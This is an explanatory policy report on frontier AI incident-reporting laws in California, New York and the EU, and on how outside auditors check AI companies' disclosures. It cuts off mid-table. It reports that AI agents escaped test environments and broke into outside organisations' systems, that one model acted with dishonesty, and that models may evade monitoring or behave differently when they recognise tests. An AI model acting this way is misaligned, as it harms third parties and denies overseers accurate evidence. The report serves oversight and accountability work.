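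Anthropic has a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each one. Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same, though they stress that the page does not prove Anthropic has met any particular standard. They also found that companies often withdraw old documents from their websites or bury them several pages deep. A page like Anthropic's would be more useful if it also kept every earlier version of each commitment, with the date and reason for each change.

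## What would undercounting mean for laws that make frontier AI companies report on themselves?

If AI companies reported serious incidents as rarely as American hospital staff did in 2008, ten incidents would have a 22% chance of producing no reports. California and the European Union already require frontier developers to report such incidents, and New York will from January 2027. In all three, the company makes the first decision about whether an event qualifies, and nobody routinely checks that the reports are complete.

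### California: four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report each "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

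Four kinds of event count. The first is injury or death resulting from an intruder accessing, altering or stealing the model's weights. The second is injury or death resulting from the developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

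SB 53 requires developers to report only a narrow list of incidents. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it led to an injury or a catastrophe.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, that fine is 0.2% of the year's revenue. Developers with less revenue than that must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

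The public will not see the reports, which are exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. There appears to be no published count of the reports received so far in California or the EU.

### New York: a shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act lists the same four kinds of incident in almost the same words. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts the act's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15 days.

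The two deadlines also start at different moments. California's starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that investigates slowly gets more time. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even without a formal conclusion.

A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, which are exempt from disclosure. It will publish its first anonymised summary of them in 2028. The office must also publish a list of the large developers registered with it, so outsiders will at least know which companies could have filed a report. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

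California and New York may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of their own, if one is created. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California would not, so California's count could fall simply because companies had started reporting to the federal government.

### The European Union: a broader definition

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

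A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets the deadlines. Signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict or recall them in the EU, and impose fines.

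| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first decides whether an event qualifies | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| What the public sees | Anonymised summary from 2027 | Anonymised summary from 2028 | No individual reports |
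| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Routine check for missing reports | None | None | None, but the Commission can demand information |

These are among the first laws of their kind. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that, as of November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea required incident reporting specifically for general-purpose AI.

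### Would the known incidents have counted?

California's definition probably leaves out most of the AI incidents that made the news in 2026. In September, for example, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the model found information online and guessed login details that it mistakenly treated as part of the exercise. Nobody seems to have been hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. On this account, the model exceeded the limits of the test by mistake and did not deceive Google, so SB 53 would not have required a report.

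The same reasoning probably applies to the agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other organisations' systems, unless one of them deceived its developer in the process. California's first summary could therefore show no incidents in 2026 even if every company had obeyed the law, because these incidents would fall outside the law's scope.

At least one report required by the EU's AI Act seems to be missing. Soares writes that Brussels has admitted that OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May 2026, when its models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The AI Office could not yet fine anyone for this. We can't calculate a reporting rate from one missing report, because nobody knows how many other incidents companies should have reported. But the case shows that a large company can miss a report even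 under close public attention.

### How could a regulator notice a missing report?

California's reporting form asks why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so the state sees a company's reasoning only for events the company has decided to report. If engineers find that a model has misled them and the legal department concludes that the catastrophic risk was not "materially increased", the state receives no report. US federal agencies, by contrast, have to mark AI uses that they presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. A similar list of borderline incidents would let the Office of Emergency Services question a company's decisions not to report.

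Requiring companies that had no incidents to say so would also help. Under SB 53, a company with no incidents files nothing, so it looks the same as one that hid three. A false declaration would probably break both the duty to report and SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. New York's office may be able to require such a declaration without a new law, since the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements.

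Large developers must send California and New York summaries of any assessments they make of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule in California, but in New York the office has to agree to it. A missing summary is easier to notice than a missing incident report because the regulator knows roughly when to expect it. Staff could also compare the summaries with the incident reports. If a company's summary described a new way that its models had evaded monitoring, but the company had reported no incident, staff would have a reason to ask about it.

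Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to both states, so each regulator could match public reports with company reports. But the regulators do not have to review public reports, and outsiders can't do the matching because the reports are confidential. The yearly summaries could at least state how many incidents were reported by companies, by the public and by both.

Comparing California's reports with New York's would reveal much less, although the definitions are almost identical. The same company files in both states, so an incident it hides from one it will probably hide from the other. The two lists would match almost perfectly, and the capture–recapture formula would wrongly estimate that hardly any incidents were missing.

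An earlier version of SB 53, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The enacted law does not require these audits. In May 2026, a senator introduced a bill in the New York State Senate for outside verification that developers comply with that state's transparency and safety rules.

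### What a year without reports would mean

The calculations below are illustrations, not estimates of how AI companies behave. They use reporting rates from other fields and invented numbers of incidents.

Suppose that ten reportable incidents happen in a year and that each has a 14% chance of being reported, the rate that government inspectors found for harm to Medicare patients in 2008. Suppose also that the incidents are independent, so that reporting one does not affect the chance of reporting another. Each incident then has an 86% chance of going unreported, and the chance that all ten do is 0.86 multiplied by itself ten times:

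0.86¹⁰ = 0.22

On average the regulator would receive 1.4 reports a year, but in 22% of such years it would receive none.

A regulator that has received no reports can also calculate how many incidents there could have been. A common rule in statistics is to reject a number only if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. With a 14% reporting rate, 19 incidents would produce no reports 5.7% of the time and 20 would produce none 4.9% of the time, so the regulator could rule out 20 or more incidents but not 19.

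| Chance that a company reports an incident | Chance that ten incidents yield no report | Most incidents that zero reports cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (drug reactions, median) | 54% | 48 |
| 14% (harm in US hospitals, 2008) | 22% | 19 |
| 33% (captured harm that US hospitals had to report outside) | 2% | 7 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 4 |

A regulator has to know the reporting rate before it can conclude much from receiving no reports. It cannot work out the rate from the reports alone, because 14 incidents with a 14% reporting rate and two incidents with a 100% reporting rate would both produce about two reports.

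A company can have a low reporting rate without much dishonesty. If it notices 60% of its reportable incidents, recognises half of those as reportable, and reports 90% of the ones it recognises, the regulator would hear about 27% of the incidents (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9). The company's lawyers might still believe that it complies almost perfectly.

### More reports and fewer incidents

Changes from year to year are even easier to misread. Suppose 20 incidents occur in the first year and companies report each with a probability of 14%. In the second year only ten occur, but companies have become better at reporting and the probability rises to 50%. The expected number of reports rises from 2.8 to 5, although the number of incidents has halved. If each incident is reported independently, the second year produces more reports than the first 78% of the time.

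Something like this could easily happen in the first years of these laws, because companies will learn what they have to report, regulators will publish guidance, and a first fine might make everyone more careful. A legislator who saw reports rise by 80% might conclude that the law had failed, even though it was starting to make companies report more fully.

Small numbers of reports can hide a real change in incidents, even if the reporting rate stays the same. If incidents fall from 20 one year to 10 the next and the rate stays at 14%, the expected number of reports falls from 2.8 to 1.4. But the second year would still have at least as many reports as the first about 32% of the time by chance. For several years, California's yearly totals will probably be too small to reveal a trend, unless incidents are much more common than the law's narrow definition suggests.

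### A handful of companies

The assumption that incidents are independent is reasonable for hospitals, where thousands of nurses and doctors decide separately what to report. It is a poor fit for frontier AI, because a small legal or safety team at each company probably decides what goes to the regulator. If that team decides a certain kind of event doesn't count, the company will report none of them.

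Suppose again that there are ten incidents and an average reporting rate of 14%, but that each company reports either all of its incidents or none. The average number of reports stays at 1.4. The chance of receiving none depends on how the incidents are spread:

| How companies decide | Chance of no reports |
|---|---|
| Each of the ten incidents separately | 22% |
| Five companies with two incidents each, all or nothing | 47% |
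| One company with all ten, all or nothing | 86% |

A shared legal interpretation can have the same effect across the whole industry. If 12 of 20 incidents happen during internal testing and every company's lawyers conclude that testing is exempt, the regulator will hear about at most eight, however diligently the companies report the rest.

Because there are so few frontier AI companies, a regulator could substantially raise the national reporting rate in a few weeks by persuading one large developer to change its policy. Raising the rate for hospitals would require changing the habits of staff at thousands of sites. An inspector could also examine every AI company instead of a sample.

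### Are rates from medicine too pessimistic?

There are good reasons to expect AI companies to report more than 14% of critical safety incidents. Most harm in hospitals is less dramatic than the events in SB 53, and staff often don't think of it as reportable. An AI accident that killed someone would probably attract journalists, police and lawyers, so a company that didn't report it would take a large risk.

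Aviation shows that high reporting rates are possible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. At that rate, if two incidents occurred, the chance that neither was reported would be under 1%. But the reports come from more than the airlines. At least ten systems besides the main one supplied reports. Air traffic staff contributed 7% of the reports in the regulator's database and added details to another 7% that others had also filed.

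There are equally good reasons to expect lower reporting rates for some AI incidents. The 14% covers only reports made within hospitals. The hospitals passed on far fewer to state authorities, and staff were no more likely to report the most serious harm. Inspectors could also check patients' records, whereas an AI model could misbehave without anyone outside the company knowing.

Deception makes undercounting worse. One of the four kinds of incident that California requires developers to report is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. If the deception succeeds, the developer does not discover the incident and so has no duty to report it. Companies will therefore tend to report only failed attempts.

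A single rate is unlikely to fit every kind of incident. The 14% figure is probably too low for deaths and attacks on outside organisations, because those affected can report them. It could be too high for deception and loss of control that stay inside a company, but no study has measured the rate for these. Internal incidents matter more for these laws, because the public has other ways of learning about deaths and outside attacks.

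### Drawing reports from more people

Much of the research on designing AI incident reporting looks to older industries for lessons. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviews nine of them, including nuclear power, aviation and pesticides, and describes how learning from a failure so that other companies can avoid it tends to conflict with holding someone accountable for the harm. Pilots are more likely to admit mistakes to an organisation that cannot punish anyone, but a regulator needs names and evidence to impose fines. Few systems do both, so the paper suggests building a separate one for each purpose.

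The US aviation regulator, for example, handed its main confidential reporting scheme to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can promise anonymity and some protection from penalties. The paper adds that regulators may prefer not to ask for reports if a high number of accidents would make them look bad. An agency that isn't responsible for preventing those accidents has less reason to avoid asking.

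California's system is designed mostly for accountability. The Office of Emergency Services might have been a good place to learn from confidential reports, because it does not regulate AI companies, but it can pass reports to other state agencies. SB 53 also gives developers no protection from penalties in return for reporting. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can sue for fines. Under either law, a company has little reason to volunteer a near miss that falls just outside the definition of a reportable incident.

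The aviation regulator also runs at least eight voluntary reporting schemes for groups including pilots, flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers. An AI equivalent could have separate channels for developers, businesses that build products on their models, and users. Some developers still give users no way to report harm, and others' forms don't always have a field for what happened. For incidents with an outside victim, better forms could raise coverage even if developers' own reporting habits stayed the same.

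### The first dispute under SB 53

In February 2026 The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded companies on their Seoul promises, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The dispute was about OpenAI's safety framework, not an unreported incident. The California law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million for those that don't.

OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated it as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required such a model to have safeguards to prevent it from acting on its own against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and it did not think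 this model could.

The disagreement is over the wording of a document that OpenAI wrote. If a court accepted the company's reading, developers would have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a vague rule is hard to break. SB 53 limits this a little by listing ten subjects that a framework must cover and by requiring a published justification within 30 days of any material change, but it does not specify how strict the safeguards must be.

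The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published both the framework and an account of the model's risks. Incident reports, however, are secret, so an outsider who learned of an incident could not tell whether the company had reported it. California could fix this without publishing the reports by confirming, on request, whether it had received one about an incident that was already public.

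### Does a test that goes wrong count as research?

The European dispute concerns incidents in summer 2026 in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic's reached three other organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, writes that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. According to a Euronews report she cites, the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

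On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions.

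The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, and some lawyers think it does not. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, described the Act as "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts something on the market. An unreleased model has not been put on the market, even if it has broken into a real company's computers.

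The Commission takes a broader view and told Soares that providers must assess and reduce serious risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's exemption for testing before release also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, though the companies could argue that they meant to keep these tests away from the real world.

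The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, because a duty to manage the risk of losing control of a model would be much weaker if it began only at release. The companies' reading has some support in the structure of the Act, and Gori says there is no clear consensus. The exemption is also harder to claim for a model that customers were already using at the time of the test.

Whether testing is covered will affect the number of reports as well as any fines. If testing is exempt, companies can leave out escapes like these and still report everything the law requires, so their coverage would look better while the AI Office learned less. If testing is covered, the AI Office should expect more reports, and the increase alone would not mean that models had become more dangerous.

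## Can outside auditors and evaluators find what AI companies leave out?

Outside auditors and evaluators can find what AI companies leave out if they see the companies' private records. Preparing material for an outside evaluator in 2026 led Anthropic to discover that it had missed a break-in by one of its models. A review of its confidential risk report also made its monitoring look weaker than it had in public. But Anthropic chose the evaluator, could refuse its requests, and in one case removed most of the best evidence from the published findings. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, but the deadlines they agreed to do not specify what the auditors will examine.

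### What each kind of access can reveal

An examiner with only public documents can check them against a list of questions and against each other, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does. This works well for finding missing details, but it can't reveal an event that nobody has mentioned publicly.

An outsider who can query a model can repeat a published test, as Epoch AI did with OpenAI's o3, or run one that the developer skipped. This can expose a wrong or misleading score, but it shows only how the model behaves now, not what happened inside the company earlier.

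Internal records and interviews can reveal every kind of gap, but how much they reveal depends on which records the examiner sees. A confidential version of a company's own report is still a self-report, so an incident that the company overlooked will be missing from it too. To find that incident, the examiner needs the logs behind the report.

In most of these arrangements, the company can refuse to share information. But a state auditor can compel a public agency to open its files, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from AI developers. Even with these powers, examiners have to know what to ask for, and they can't obtain records that were never kept.

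| What the examiner may see | False statement | Missing detail | Event never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Only if sources conflict | Yes | No |
| The model, through an interface | Yes, about behaviour or scores | Yes, by running the missing test | Only if the model does it again |
| The company's confidential report | Sometimes | Yes | Only if the company knew of it |
| Internal logs and staff | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company shares the right logs |
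| Anything the examiner demands | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a record exists |

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has worked at several of these levels. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. For a March review of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model, METR (2026) received five passages that the company had cut from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

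### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers the company's models up to 15 July. One of its three main subjects is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, but noted that the evidence could still support a rating of very low.

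The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if it were wrong. Those safeguards include automated monitoring of how its own staff use the models.

METR's assessment of this argument appeared in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but did not alter their conclusions.

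Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. The reason could soon matter. If a model is safe because it can't do catastrophic harm, a more capable successor may not be safe. Good training and monitoring would be more likely to protect against the successor too.

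Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected the risk if it had been higher.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version would have seen a rating of low, a hint that very low might also be justified, and a long appendix describing the monitoring and some of its limitations. A careful reader might have found weak points in the argument but would still have overestimated the monitoring.

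Every sentence in the public version could be true without the withheld examples. Omitting them did not change the conclusion, but it made the evidence for that conclusion look stronger than it was. The review could not have found an incident that was also missing from the internal version.

METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the claim, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the company's evidence. Its own tests of the model helped persuade it, as did the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR also found that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarising a survey about the use of its model.

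Anyone who recorded only whether the evaluator agreed would count both reviews as clean passes. An audit is much more useful if the auditors judge separately whether a claim is true and whether the company's evidence establishes it.

### A speed-up of "not yet" two

METR also examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, this time with far more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks from 12 August on the work, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

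A public statement can be accurate and still leave a wrong impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

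A public reader could reasonably have taken the phrase to mean 1.3 or 1.5. The difference also affected the safety argument. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential details that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly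 what is missing.

Anthropic could have vetoed the misalignment review but removed nothing from it, whereas it cut most of the key evidence from the more thorough assessment. The most likely reason is that the misalignment reviewers had seen only a report, while the other team had seen data that a competitor would want. As evaluators get deeper access, the public may therefore see a smaller share of what they find.

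### The fourth incident

The clearest case of a previously undisclosed event came to light during preparation for an outside review. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought the models could have reached the internet.

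Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts. The company noticed them in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Its first disclosure had therefore covered at most 75% of such incidents.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious or worse.

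Anthropic, not METR, discovered the fourth incident, because someone at Anthropic had to collect the files for the audit. A study that counted only the omissions reported in auditors' published findings would miss this benefit of auditing.

The larger search is still self-reported. Anthropic chose the transcripts, decided how serious an incident had to be, and used its own model as the reviewer. The search found the four incidents again, but that is a weak test because the company already knew what they looked like. An outside auditor could plant unfamiliar incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. If the search found 15 out of 20, its coverage would be about 75%, provided the planted incidents were as hard to spot as real ones.

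### What a government test added

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests and keeps its own records, so a developer can't leave out what happened. On 4 August 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had acted against real people and organisations during a security test in July. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), 11 weeks later.

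AISI made the event public and reported how often it happened. The model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The number of runs matters because, at that rate, a tester who stopped after ten would have had about a 10% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

The institute and Anthropic each reported something that the other could not easily have supplied. When the institute replayed the scenario for its October follow-up, it found that telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely. Anthropic read the transcripts closely and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

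However, AISI was only partly an outsider here, because it was also reporting on its own decision to leave internet access on. That was its normal practice for such tests at the time, but no longer is.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

Evaluators can rely less and less on a model behaving the same way outside a test as it does in one. Anthropic's August report listed as a limitation that its models might recognise tests more often than the company believed. When AISI replayed its scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often and more often said that they were being tested. The newer models may behave better, recognise tests more easily, or both.

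A good test result could be misleading if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real, and never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, the tester will see misconduct in 4% of runs. If the next version recognises 95% of tests, that figure will fall to 1%, an apparent fourfold improvement, even though the model's real-world behaviour has not changed.

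Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In the four incidents Anthropic disclosed, it had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to real systems. A model that believes it is in a test may do things it would otherwise avoid. The size and direction of the error in test results therefore depend on what kind of test the model believes it is taking.

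More testing of the same sort won't solve this. Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognizes a test, since it could recognize one without mentioning it. Records of ordinary use are better evidence because nobody staged them, but only the company can provide them. That is a strong reason to give evaluators access to internal logs as well as the model. It also makes weak monitoring more worrying, because monitoring produces much of the evidence about how models behave outside tests.

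### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed plan for auditing AI companies comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Brundage is at AVERI, an organisation that works on auditing frontier AI, and his co-authors include McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database. The plan defines an audit as rigorous checking of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its practices, by a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

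| Level | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavier reliance on what the company provides | Proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
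| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels help readers tell a light review from a thorough one, even when newspapers could describe both as "METR's review of Anthropic". METR's misalignment review seems to belong near the bottom of the scale because it relied on a document written by the company, while the eleven-week assessment was closer to AAL-2.

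Only AAL-4 audits are described as ruling out significant deception, and nobody can perform one yet. For now, an audit can find mistakes, careless omissions and some deliberate ones, but a company determined to hide something from its auditor might succeed.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want findings to expire when those conditions change. METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, so under that rule its agreement would lapse once Anthropic had a much more capable model.

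Several of the plan's co-authors work for organisations, including METR, that could be paid to do these audits. That is a reason to scrutinise who would set the standards, though these co-authors probably also know the most about what an audit can achieve.

### The White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump in September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but at first it had no dates.

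The White House published requirements for AI companies in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

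The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the list of deadlines does not specify what they may see, how independent they must be, or what they will publish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31, without giving the auditor a single file. The order of the dates is also awkward, because the auditors are due a month before the standards they might be expected to check.

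The accord's wording seems to allow quite different arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as a commitment to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". An auditor would normally check a company against a standard, while an evaluator might investigate a narrower question, such as whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Both are useful, but six companies could each keep the pledge with a different kind of examination, and nobody could compare them.

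*Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House has considered making the accord binding. That would add little unless the rules also specified what the auditor must see and report. New York City's hiring law already requires outside audits, but the state Comptroller's staff found many potential problems in them that the city had missed.

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, has a more basic objection to auditing. She thinks outside investigators should concentrate for now on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can, because companies' claims about risk are too vague to check and no company's claims cover all the important questions. METR's work at Anthropic supports her view, since its most useful findings were specific facts, such as the weaker monitoring and the figure of 1.97, that a pass-or-fail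 verdict would have left out.

### Who chooses the examiner?

In most of these arrangements, the company picks the evaluator, decides when the work starts and what to share, and sees the text before publication. It may also pay the evaluator. An evaluator that depends on a company for income or access has a reason not to upset it, even if nobody applies pressure.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though the company gave it free use of its models for the assessment of research speed. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic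 can withdraw METR's access at will.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank can't remove those examiners, while METR has no right to stay. METR's reviews show that an evaluator with friendly connections can publish unwelcome findings, but not what METR might have found if it had that right, or whether it softened any findings.

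Publishing the terms of access is one way to address these worries. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, desks and access to internal tools. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Anthropic gave up its veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

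These terms are better than the earlier ones, but "details of model design" could still cover a lot of technical evidence. Access also works only if employees talk freely. One of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that month said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

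Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. An accreditation scheme would test auditors' competence. An "auditor of auditors" would oversee them and could revoke their accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that has overseen American company auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

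Evidence from other fields suggests that such rules can work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. The factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent others to recheck some of the readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution.

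The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which helped most. Some separate evidence on inspection comes from financial audits. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom worked in countries that barred American inspectors. Auditors who could be inspected reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and gave more warnings that a client might fail.

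Copying the Gujarat scheme for AI would be difficult. Random assignment requires enough qualified auditors, and few organisations can assess a frontier model. Rotation also requires enough auditors, and it loses the knowledge they build up about a company. METR, for example, has presumably learned where to look at Anthropic through repeated reviews. Paying auditors from a common fund would be easier, because it only requires a handful of rich companies to agree.

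Rechecking may be the most practical part of the Gujarat inspections to copy. An inspector there could remeasure the same chimney. For AI, a second evaluator could receive the private evidence behind a few randomly chosen findings and assess it without knowing what the first evaluator concluded. The public still wouldn't see the evidence, but it would learn how often two qualified outsiders agreed.

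## Why do organisations stay silent, and what would make them report?

An organisation may leave something out of a disclosure because it does not know about it, thinks the rules do not cover it, or prefers to keep quiet. Fines mainly affect the last reason, and California's fines for AI companies are small compared with the losses an honest report could cause. Protecting employees who speak up and punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself may each do more to encourage reporting.

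### Ignorance, scope and silence

| Cause of the gap | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
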